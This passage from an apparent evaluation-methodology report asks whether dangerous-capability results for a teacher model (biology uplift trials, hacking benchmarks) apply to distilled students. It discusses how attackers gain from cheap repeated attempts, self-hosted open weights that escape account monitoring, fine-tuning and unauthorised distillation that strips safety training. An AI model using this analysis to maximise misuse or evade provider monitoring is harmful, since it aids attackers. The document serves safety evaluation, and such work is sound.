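Accuracy alone doesn't determine which of two models gives more uplift, as an example with invented numbers shows. A novice with s₀ = 25% follows 60% of all advice. A teacher that is right 60% of the time gives this person an uplift of 21 points, and a student that is right 50% of the time gives 15 points. If the student explains its reasons more clearly, so that the novice follows 80% of its right advice and only 50% of its wrong advice, its uplift rises to about 24 points. That is more than the teacher's, although the student is still less accurate. An expert with s₀ = 80% who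 also follows 60% of the teacher's advice loses 12 points by using it.

A smaller model changes several things for its user at once:

| What changes | In a smaller model | Likely effect on uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Usually lower, above all on obscure facts | Lower |
| Confident errors | Probably more of them, in answers that look just as polished | Lower, because novices follow them |
| Clarity | Depends on training more than on size | Either |
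| Speed | Faster answers, so more questions in the same time | Higher if the user is short of time |
| Refusals | More or fewer, depending on what the student learned | Either |
| Steering | Needs more precise questions, examples and corrections | Lower for novices, with less effect on experts |

Chaganti's distillation experiments are relevant to two of these rows. The reasoning teacher's students improved more in form than in faithfulness, which is how a student ends up making confident errors. The original small model did far better on one label once its prompt contained a few worked examples. An expert could supply such examples but a novice probably couldn't, so the novice may lose more by switching from teacher to student.

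### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory, the 153-participant trial that CSIS mentions. The researchers recruited people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

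The participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling two DNA molecules and producing virus particles. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no protocols, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Those in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models.

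The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with both AI and internet access did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no significant difference.

Other results tended to favour the AI group, which succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more of the AI group than the other group completed each of 21 steps.

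After seeing how few participants had finished, the researchers pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI help would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value lies in this range with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with AI help moderately reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

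The trial was too small for the success rates Hong and colleagues observed. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Much also depended on the users. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did not do detectably better at cell culture. In the DNA assembly task, models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate, which a faster student model would not have improved. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

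### What the null result covers

It would be a mistake to carry "no uplift" over from this trial to a student. What can carry over is the largest effect that the data leave open, and that depends on how the threshold is written:

| Threshold written as | Observed | Upper limit from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A success rate with AI | 5.2% | About 11.5% |
| A difference from internet alone | −1.4 points | About +7 points |
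| A ratio to internet alone | 0.79 | 2.62 |

The limit for the success rate is a one-sided 95% bound calculated from four successes among 77 people, and the limit for the difference is the top of a two-sided 95% interval calculated from the counts in both groups. This trial would be reassuring under a policy that required safeguards once a model added 10 successes per 100 novices, but it would provide little information for applying a policy that required them once a model doubled the success rate.

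The success rate can also be used directly in the upper-bound inference. With b at 11.5% and a threshold t of 20%, as in the earlier examples, the student would still be below the threshold if novices did up to 8.5 points better with it than they did with the models in the trial. This margin is comfortable for a student that is weaker than those models at everything that helped the participants. The participants could also choose among several strong models and check one against another, so a weaker model used alone would probably have helped them less.

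The limits apply only to similar users doing similar work. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. People with more training, more time or better tools could do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

None of this covers a newer small model that outperforms the ones tested. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a tracker of published scores, lists results on VCT, the virology troubleshooting test. It gives 44% for o3, which was available from the start of the trial, and 43% for Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only in the last five days. xAI reported 54.5% for Grok 4 Fast, a quick and cheap model released soon after the trial ended. Developers run the test differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But applying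 the trial's results to Grok 4 Fast would require showing that it was weaker than the models the participants used, and it seems to be stronger on this test.

A lower score on VCT wouldn't show that the trial's result applies to a later model either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the trial and scores 40%, slightly below o3 and Opus 4.1. But wrong DNA sequences and materials were a large part of what held the participants back, and VCT, a virology troubleshooting test, measures little of that. A later model could be no better at troubleshooting but still remove the obstacle by designing sequences correctly. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems specialised in biology that make far fewer errors in sequence analysis.

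Larger models have become more capable since the 2025 trial in Boston. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. This doesn't contradict the trial, which tested novices, but student models distilled from such a model have a much stronger teacher than any used in the trial.

### Novices working at a computer

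A study of the same generation of models found much larger uplift on tasks that need no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and working without them. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long coding task, either with or without the models. The time limit for the longest task was 13 hours.

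The paper's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the adjusted accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, are consistent with 4.16 being an odds ratio too. An odds ratio of 4.16 raises a 5% success rate to 18%, which is 3.6 times as high. The uplift is about 13 percentage points.

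On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% and 10.4%. With AI, they beat the experts' scores on both tests (22.2% and 31.0%), although the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90. The only task set on which AI gave no benefit was a long virology design problem. Novices scored 53.4% on it with AI and 58.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. For this problem, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper describing the method, so participants did not have to find it.

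The two trials used several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices using these models answered questions at a computer about 3.6 times as accurately, but in the laboratory the best estimate of the improvement was a factor of 1.42 per task, and there was no gain on the whole workflow. A developer can't carry over an uplift figure from question answering to laboratory work even for the same model, let alone from a teacher model to its student.

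### Why a benchmark score does not predict uplift

In the same study, models working alone often beat novices who were using them:

| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone | Novices' score as a share of the models' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 100% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 51% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% | 70% |
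| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average) | 260% |

The last column ranges from half to more than double, whereas it would be roughly constant if uplift followed from the model's score. A developer therefore can't test the student alone and multiply its score by a fixed ratio to estimate uplift. Some of the spread has other causes. The two unlabeled figures seem to be for the best model rather than the average, and the last row falls to 132% when measured against the best model. Some participants also found questions from Humanity's Last Exam online, and the models answered after a single prompt, which may have understated their ability. But even the rows for molecular biology and LAB-Bench differ widely.

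Participants lost some of the models' accuracy in how they used the answers. Most (83%) tried to verify what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who doubts a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues associate more deference to the models with better scores. Novices who reject correct answers have a low h in the formula above. A student model that persuaded them to accept correct answers more often could make up for being correct less often.

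Neither trial shows much about how individual models differ, because participants chose freely among them. Zhang and colleagues note that only 11% of participants used Opus 4, which became available halfway through, and that it had no significant effect on the results. The models did differ in how often they refused. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models alone on the virology design problem, two refused most or all of the prompts. Yet about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, perhaps because they could turn to another model. Refusals would matter far more to someone with access to only one student model.

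Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible wrong answer can hinder a malicious user more than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. If so, a student that makes confident errors more often is less useful to malicious users than its refusal rate would suggest. A developer shouldn't count on this, since the same errors mislead legitimate users and a determined attacker can check the answers with a better model.

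Some benchmarks are also too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* finds that models score close to perfectly on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, with VCT an exception. A teacher and a student that both answer nearly everything correctly may still differ greatly in how well they guide a novice through two days of planning.

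### Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in the same trial

Of these studies, Anthropic's planning trial comes closest to measuring uplift for a larger and a smaller model from one developer. Groups of 8 to 10 participants, hired through two outside companies, spent up to two days drafting a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed and extended reasoning and research tools added. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

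| Group | Average score | Difference from control | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not reach the level that requires its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but it could not be sure about Opus 4, which came too close to that level. It released Opus 4 with those safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them.

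The conclusion about Sonnet 4 depends on what the ± figures mean, which the system card doesn't specify. If they are standard deviations across groups of nine, the 95% interval for Sonnet 4's ratio runs from roughly 1.2 to 2.5, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. If they are 95% intervals, the ratio could be as high as about 3.0. Opus 4's ratio could exceed 2.8 on either reading. The 21-point gap between the two models is larger than chance would explain on both readings, but not if the figures are standard errors.

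The Sonnet 4 group also used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the one it released. The true gap may therefore be smaller than 21 points. Anthropic was thus carrying a result over from the snapshot to a released model that was probably stronger. It said it expected that further testing would not change the decision, and Deloitte's expert red-teamers supported this by placing Sonnet 4 clearly below Opus 4.

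Predicting Sonnet 4's uplift from its scores would have given too high a figure. On two long virology tasks that the models carried out by themselves, Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, and Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.720. Sonnet 4's scores were therefore 66% and 88% of Opus 4's. A developer who scaled down Opus 4's uplift of 38 points in proportion would have expected 25 or 34 points, but Sonnet 4's uplift was 17 points, or 45% of Opus 4's. The weaker snapshot may explain part of the shortfall. Another part may arise because uplift depends on how far the model is above the baseline, and a model that loses a third of its accuracy loses more than a third of that margin.

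Other Claude models don't even rank in the same order on VCT as in trials with participants. Sonnet 4 scored below the older Sonnet 3.7 on VCT, yet its uplift in the planning trial was higher (1.70 times versus 1.53). This may be because the participants were different, since Anthropic had tested Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round and regraded the results with the new rubric. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar mismatch in a trial on virology protocols. Participants made an average of 5.6 critical errors with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, although the two models have almost the same VCT score. The summary gives no intervals, so this difference could be due to chance.

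Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 belong to the same family, but Anthropic doesn't describe one as distilled from the other. Their results show how far uplift can differ between two sizes of model, but not how distillation affects it. None of these trials gave one group a teacher model and another group a student distilled from it. Human uplift trials of any kind were rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial for only one of them, Anthropic.

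### Positive results

If a trial shows that the teacher gives large uplift, concluding that the student does too is a lower-bound inference, which needs a limit on how much uplift the student lost. Sonnet 4's users gained 21 points less than Opus 4's, a gap of more than half the larger model's uplift, and a distilled student could lose more or less than that. The teacher's result is still a good reason to give the student the same safeguards until someone has tested it, because the trial has already shown that the harmful task is within reach of the users tested.

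In Anthropic's case, that caution would have meant applying Opus 4's result to Sonnet 4 and adding safeguards that, by the company's own assessment, Sonnet 4 did not need. Anthropic also could not have used Opus 4's result to show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold of 2.8. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, but its uncertainty extended well above 2.8, so Sonnet 4 could have scored lower than Opus 4 and still exceeded the threshold. Anthropic could justify the lighter safeguards only by testing Sonnet 4 itself.

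A trial can also find real uplift and still be reassuring. Sonnet 4 raised participants' scores by 17 points, and Anthropic judged that uplift acceptable. Before applying this result to a student weaker than Sonnet 4, an evaluator would need to check whether the upper end of Sonnet 4's interval is below the threshold, and whether users would get more out of the student than out of Sonnet 4.

### Null results

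A null result is useful for judging a weaker model when the trial was large enough to rule out a worrying effect. It is much less useful when participants would have done badly, or well, with or without the model. In the laboratory trial, only about 6% of each group finished the core tasks, so there was little chance of detecting a benefit from the model. In the virology design problem, both groups already had the most important information from the published paper. A student model would probably have provided no benefit there either, but we could not conclude from this that it wouldn't help novices who have to find the method themselves.

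Whether the null result carries over to the student also depends on its cause. If the teacher's answers were too poor to help, a student with poorer answers shouldn't help more. But if the teacher could give good answers and the participants failed to elicit them, the result reflects the participants' skill in 2025. People are getting more practice with AI, and better interfaces require less skill. Users of a student released a year after its teacher's trial may therefore get more from it than the participants got from the teacher. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models alone often outperform their users suggests that the participants could have got much more from the teacher.

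This objection has limits. It also applies to a new trial of the student, which would include only the users of that time. Better prompting will not overcome a lack of manual skill, which is the obstacle in much of the cell culture work. The objection is strongest for planning, design and troubleshooting, where a model's written answer is most of what the user needs.

### Negative results

People sometimes do worse with a model than without it, because they follow its bad advice when they could have found good advice elsewhere. A less accurate student would also hold them back if they follow right and wrong advice equally often. Their uplift is then h · (a − s₀), and if the teacher's accuracy is below the baseline, the student's is too.

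Carrying over a result from the teacher to the student can fail when users treat the two models differently. Suppose users succeed 50% of the time without AI, the teacher is right 40% of the time, and users follow 80% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. Their success rate falls by 8 points, to 42%. The student is right only 35% of the time, but its mistakes are cruder, so users follow 80% of its right advice and only 40% of its wrong advice. Their success rate is then 51%, so the student helps users slightly even though it is less accurate than the teacher, which harms them.

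A negative result also depends heavily on who took part in the trial. An expert who does worse by trusting a model may learn within weeks when to ignore it, while a novice, who starts from a lower baseline, may have benefited from the same advice from the start. A developer who cites a trial in which trained biologists did worse with the teacher model has not shown whether the student model would help a beginner.

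## Conditions under which the smaller model exceeds the larger one

The teacher's result fails as an upper bound on the student's risk if people are more likely to succeed at the risky task with the student than that result implies. The student may have become better than its teacher in the relevant field. It can also exceed the bound while being worse on each attempt, because it is cheaper or easier to obtain or because the teacher's measured score was too low.

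### Training after distillation

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the common view that distillation puts a ceiling on the student's performance. This is roughly right for pure imitation. The loss is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does, so a perfectly trained student would equal its teacher. The ceiling no longer holds once the student has another source of information about which answers are good.

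Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, built an answer key from the teacher's own answers. The teacher answered each question many times, and an answer entered the key if more than 70% of the attempts agreed on it. A second model learned from this key to tell the student's good solutions from its bad ones, and reinforcement learning then trained the student to write solutions that this model rated highly. A majority answer is usually more accurate than a single one, which probably explains how a student could outperform its teacher without outside help.

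In newer methods, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores every token. *Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds answer keys to this process. It weights each of the teacher's corrections by 1 + λc, kept within fixed limits, where c estimates how much following that correction would raise the student's share of right answers and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The teacher's corrections therefore affect the student less where imitation would not help.

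Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, used no answer keys. They found that teacher and student disagreed 3.5 times as strongly about style tokens as about mathematical ones, so much of ordinary on-policy distillation goes into copying the teacher's wording. Their method compares the student with its own pretrained base model and strengthens the existing differences wherever the teacher favors the same direction. The teacher determines the direction of each change but not its size, so the student can exceed the teacher.

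The table gives scores in per cent. The last four rows are averages over mathematics tests, and the first of these rows is based on a different set of tests from the other three.

| Student and teacher | Test | Imitation only | With the added method | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Llama 8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.8 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3B, Llama 8B | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 31.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 |
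| Llama 3B, Llama 70B | GSM8K | 80.7 | 82.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3B, Llama 70B | MMLU-Pro | 41.5 | 44.5 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 25.3 | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 30B | Mathematics | 43.2 | 53.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B | Mathematics | 62.8 | 70.6 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 30B | Mathematics | 65.7 | 76.1 | 73.8 |

Some students outscored their teachers, but only by 0.1 to 2.3 points, and each had at least a quarter as many parameters as its teacher. A student of that relative size can still fall behind, as in the experiments by Fang, Zhong and colleagues, where a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 9 points below a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The Llama student that beat its teacher on GSM8K scored 4 points below it on altered versions of the same problems, so some of its gain may have been specific to GSM8K.

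The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student had averaged only 37.0 before this training, in a mode without a separate reasoning trace. The smallest student's answers quickly grew from about 1,700 tokens to about 6,000 when the same teacher trained it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from ability the students already had but did not show.

A student can also outscore its teacher on individual tests while scoring lower on average. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher from Xiaomi's MiMo family, the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 59.3% against the teacher's 70.2%, but it scored higher on two of the six tests. These studies mostly cover mathematics, and none tested dangerous capabilities.

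Specialisation can produce larger gains. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of it trained to work on the command line, where much hacking also takes place. Tmax-9B solved 55.1% of the tasks in one set and 31.5% in a harder set, compared with 42.0% and 21.6% for the original. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, still did much better, solving 72.8% and 62.3%. Some small models do outperform larger ones in a narrow field. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports scores of 0.743 for GLM-5.3-flash and 0.690 for Claude Opus 5 on a test of turning threat reports into queries that detect attacks, though these two models come from different companies.

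If the student had several teachers, the reference model may not be the one that taught it the dangerous skill. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes small models trained on physics problems written by a frontier model, and notes that the frontier model's knowledge of physics limits what they can learn from those problems. The limit depends on which model supplied the material, so a student that learned programming from a specialised coding model could be better at finding vulnerabilities than the general model whose test result the developer cites. Newer data has a similar effect, since a student may have been trained on information about vulnerabilities that became public after its teacher's training ended. Gemini 3.5 Flash beats the older 3.1 Pro on several benchmarks, which shows how quickly a small model can pass an ageing reference model.

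In all these cases, it is false that the student is no better than its teacher at the abilities the task needs. The developer can see warning signs in its own training records, such as reinforcement learning after distillation, a later data cut-off, a second teacher or examples chosen from a risky field. An outsider has less evidence, but has reason to doubt the inference if the student beats its teacher on any test in the relevant field, even if the student's average is lower.

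### More attempts for the same money

Suppose that the teacher succeeds in 30% of attempts and the student in only 5%, but that the student costs a twentieth as much to run. Twenty attempts with the student then cost as much as one with the teacher, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%

If p_T and p_S are the success rates per attempt and c_T and c_S the costs, the student gives the better chance for the same money whenever

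c_T / c_S > ln(1 − p_T) / ln(1 − p_S)

The right-hand side is about 7 in this example, so the student is the better choice if it is more than about seven times cheaper, whatever the budget. The formula holds only if attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A student could average 5% by solving a tenth of all tasks half the time and never solving the rest. Twenty attempts at each task would then solve only 10% of tasks, far below the teacher's 30%. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of solving a problem in ten attempts. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

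A smaller model can outperform a larger one when it gets more attempts. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at every command-line task. On the easier set, Tmax-9B solved 84.0% of tasks at least once, while GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% on the first try. On the harder set, the same comparison was about even, with 61.8% for Tmax-9B and 62.3% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 stayed ahead when it also had 32 attempts, solving 92.0% of the easier set. An attacker who could buy 32 attempts with the small model for the price of one with the large model would therefore solve more of the easier tasks with the small one. This would also hold for a somewhat smaller price difference, because the first few extra attempts add the most.

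In these figures, the benchmark's checks determined whether any attempt had succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues also had models choose the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on the easier set. Random choice would succeed on 42.0% of tasks and perfect choice on 85.0%. The success rate was 54.2% when Qwen3.5-9B made the choice and 64.6% when GLM-5.2 did. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B had succeeded in only one of its 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. A small model that must pick its own best answer thus loses most of the benefit of repeated attempts, and here it still scored well below GLM-5.2's single attempt.

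Iyengar derives how much an unreliable check costs. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the check accepts a right attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the user submits one of the accepted attempts at random, the chance of success after N attempts is

S = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

S never exceeds a / s, however large N becomes. For the student in the example, a check that accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones reduces the success rate from 64% to about 31%, almost the same as the teacher's rate with one attempt. More attempts would hardly help, because the limit a / s is 32%.

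*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that hacking often provides a reliable check of success that other fields lack, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. It distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own machine, from targets on which earlier attempts have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks accounts. Repeated attempts are much more useful against the first kind. Growing a pathogen offers neither a reliable check of success nor the ability to reset after a failed attempt.

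A cheap model can also do more within one attempt. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, under a spending limit. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges by the time it had spent 80 cents per attempt, using about 96 tool calls in each. The more expensive v4 Pro solved 43.9% with a limit of 75 cents, using about 21 calls per attempt. The ranking reversed on a defensive task where both could spend up to $2.10, with Pro earning 78% of the points and Flash 73%.

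Low prices don't always make up for lower ability. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model needed 16 attempts and a majority vote to match one answer from a 32-billion-parameter model on easy and medium problems. That took about 3.5 times as much computation, estimated from parameter counts. On hard problems, none of the vote counts tested was enough. The advantage of a cheap model also shrinks when every attempt must succeed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), 18 models each attempted 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by cost per success but second by cost per task completed all 20 times.

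Further training can widen or narrow a smaller model's lead over a larger one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. A student that beats its teacher when each gets one attempt may therefore trail it when each gets many, or the reverse.

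The assumption that the student is no better than its teacher also fails here, but only if the threat model measures the budget in money. The signs of this failure are that the price ratio is above the break-even value, the success rate keeps rising with more attempts, and a program can check the task's outcome.

### A teacher's score that is too low

A larger model's score can be a misleading reference when refusals count as failures. Kassianik and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models 117 attempts each at hacking challenges, ending an attempt at the first refusal and counting it as a failure. Sol, the largest, refused 106 times and scored 9.4%, while the smaller Luna scored 79.5%. A developer who took Sol's score as the upper limit for Luna would have underestimated Luna by 70 percentage points.

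The counts show how little the low score says about Sol's ability:

| Model | Success rate, hacking | Attempts refused | Successes among the other attempts | Success rate if no refused attempt had failed | Score, defensive task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 11 of 11 | 100% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 77 of 78 | 99% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 93 of 107 | 88% | 83.7% |

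The fourth and fifth columns follow from the published rates. Sol solved every challenge it didn't refuse, although those may have been unusually easy. A cautious evaluator should count every refusal as a possible success, so the test sets no upper limit on Sol's capability. On the defensive task, which none of the three refused, Sol scored about 8 points higher than Luna.

Weak elicitation is a less visible cause of low scores. Wei and colleagues tested an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 58% of a set of beginners' hacking challenges in a single attempt. They raised its success rate to above 80% without help from a stronger model, using eight hours of computation on one data-centre chip, costing less than $36. The largest gain came from letting the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, which worked better than the same number of plain repeats. They note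 that published tests of leading models from 2024 and 2025 stopped at 10 to 30 attempts per task, and they recommend adding attempts and steps until the score stops rising.

If the teacher's evaluators stopped earlier than that, the student may exceed the teacher's score without being more capable, because its users try harder. The premise that the evaluators brought out the teacher's best performance is then false. The clearest sign of this is refusals in the transcripts. Other signs are attempts that ended at a time or spending limit, a score that was still climbing when the test stopped, and a teacher that does much worse on a dangerous task than on a harmless one that needs similar skills, as Sol did. A developer can often fix this by testing the teacher again without refusals.

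### Open weights

A teacher and a student can be equally capable and still pose different risks if the developer serves one through its own systems and publishes the weights of the other. Suppose that an attacker succeeds in 2% of attempts with either model, and that the teacher's provider has a 10% chance of detecting the misuse at each attempt and closing the account. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing access is

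p / (p + q − pq) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10 − 0.002) ≈ 17%

where p is the chance of success and q the chance of detection. With a copy of the student on the attacker's own computer, q is zero, so success is only a matter of time and money if the attempts are independent. The numbers are invented, and a real attacker might open a second account, but monitoring clearly limits how far a hosted model's low success rate can add up.

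Published weights also let an attacker change the model. In one experiment by Wei and colleagues, the Qwen model did better on challenges it had not trained on after training on just 33 of its own successful attempts. Longer training made its attempts less varied, which reduced the benefit of repeating them. Such training takes place before the attack, so it is useful even against a target that allows only one attempt.

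The developer of an open-weight student can't withdraw the weights later, so an evaluation result has to cover every improvement that users may make while the model remains useful. This calls for a wider margin. If the threshold is 20% and the student starts at the teacher's upper bound of 14%, a relative improvement of 40% would bring it to 19.6%. With an upper bound of 15%, the same improvement would bring it to 21%. The improvement on beginners' challenges may be a poor guide to harder tasks, but a gain of this size could easily eliminate a margin that is adequate for a hosted model.

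This argument has limits. If people can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little risk. Small open-weight models are also valuable to legitimate users, for instance on devices with no reliable connection. And availability alone doesn't make a weak model dangerous. If the teacher failed by a wide margin after thorough fine-tuning and without refusals, its result may well apply to an open-weight student.

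The faulty premise is that both models have the same users, tools, safeguards and access. The threat scenario often changes too. Noticing this doesn't require a test. The release plan shows whether people can download the weights and what hardware the model needs, and the teacher's evaluation report should show whether the evaluators fine-tuned the teacher.

### Distillation by outsiders

Every student discussed so far came from a developer that had some control over how it was made and released. An outsider can also train a student on the outputs of another company's model without permission, and the teacher's developer may never see that student. The Frontier Model Forum calls this practice adversarial distillation, and warned in a February 2026 brief that malicious actors can use it to copy a model's core abilities without its safety measures. How much ability they obtain depends partly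 on how many outputs they collect and how much computation they have for training.

The brief lists four groups of abilities that such actors seek: mathematical and scientific reasoning, programming and tool use over long tasks, interpreting images and diagrams, and general reasoning. It links the first to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the second to cyberattacks. According to the brief, a student distilled for programming keeps strong coding abilities but little or none of the teacher's safety training. This is plausible, because solved programming problems contain hardly any refusals for the student to learn from. But the brief reports no experiment or measured case, and the Forum's members have a commercial interest in discouraging others from copying their models.

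The teacher's safeguards also restrict what an outsider can copy. If the teacher refuses questions about dangerous pathogens, the student's training data won't include its answers to them. The outsider usually has only written answers, often without the full reasoning, and must start from its own model. The copy may therefore be much weaker than the original in the most dangerous fields. But the starting model may already contain the information the teacher refused to give, and better general reasoning could help it use that information.

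If the teacher was acceptable because it was too weak to cause harm, the student is unlikely to have learned enough from it to cause that harm, although the student may have had other teachers or a stronger starting model. If the teacher was acceptable only because of its safeguards, the decision to release it does not show that the student is safe. That conclusion would require the student to have equal safeguards, which it does not, and to be weaker than the teacher, for which nobody has evidence.

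Outsiders rarely announce that they have copied a model, so this failure is the hardest of the five to observe. The teacher's developer can look for unusual patterns of use, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that detection is difficult because every distillation method it describes also has harmless uses. Other people may notice a model that comes close to a leading one in mathematics or programming but refuses far fewer requests and has no published evaluations or account of its training data. These signs don't prove copying, since a developer can reach similar scores independently. But without published evaluations, anyone who wants to know what the model can do has to test it directly.

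## Testing whether a result carries over

A developer can check whether a teacher's result applies to a student without repeating the whole evaluation. It gives both models a bridging test, a small test of the abilities that matter for the threat, and runs the full evaluation on the student only if the comparison comes out badly. The steps are:

1. Name the threat scenario, including the attacker's skills, tools and budget.
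2. List the abilities that each route to the harm requires.
3. For each ability, choose tests that predicted the full result on earlier models.
4. Set the margin, meaning the difference between the two models that will trigger full testing.
5. Run both models with equal elicitation effort.
6. Compare them item by item.

The margin comes before the runs because a developer who has seen the scores can usually find a margin that the student passes.

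### From a threat scenario to a set of tests

Suppose the scenario is that a criminal with modest programming skills wants to break into small companies' networks and can spend $1,000 on computation. The abilities might be finding a weakness, writing code that exploits it, noticing when an attempt has failed, and keeping track of a long operation. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, recommends basing threat models partly on past attacks, testing models as agents with tools, and including precisely specified human baselines.

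Tests that score only final answers can miss abilities an agent needs. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar scores on ordinary mathematics benchmarks but differed considerably in the skills an agent uses to solve such problems. Developers can match test items to abilities by labeling each item with the demands it makes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) builds a model's profile from these labels and the model's own answers. This method suits a developer with only two models to compare, because the profile doesn't depend on results from a large population of models.

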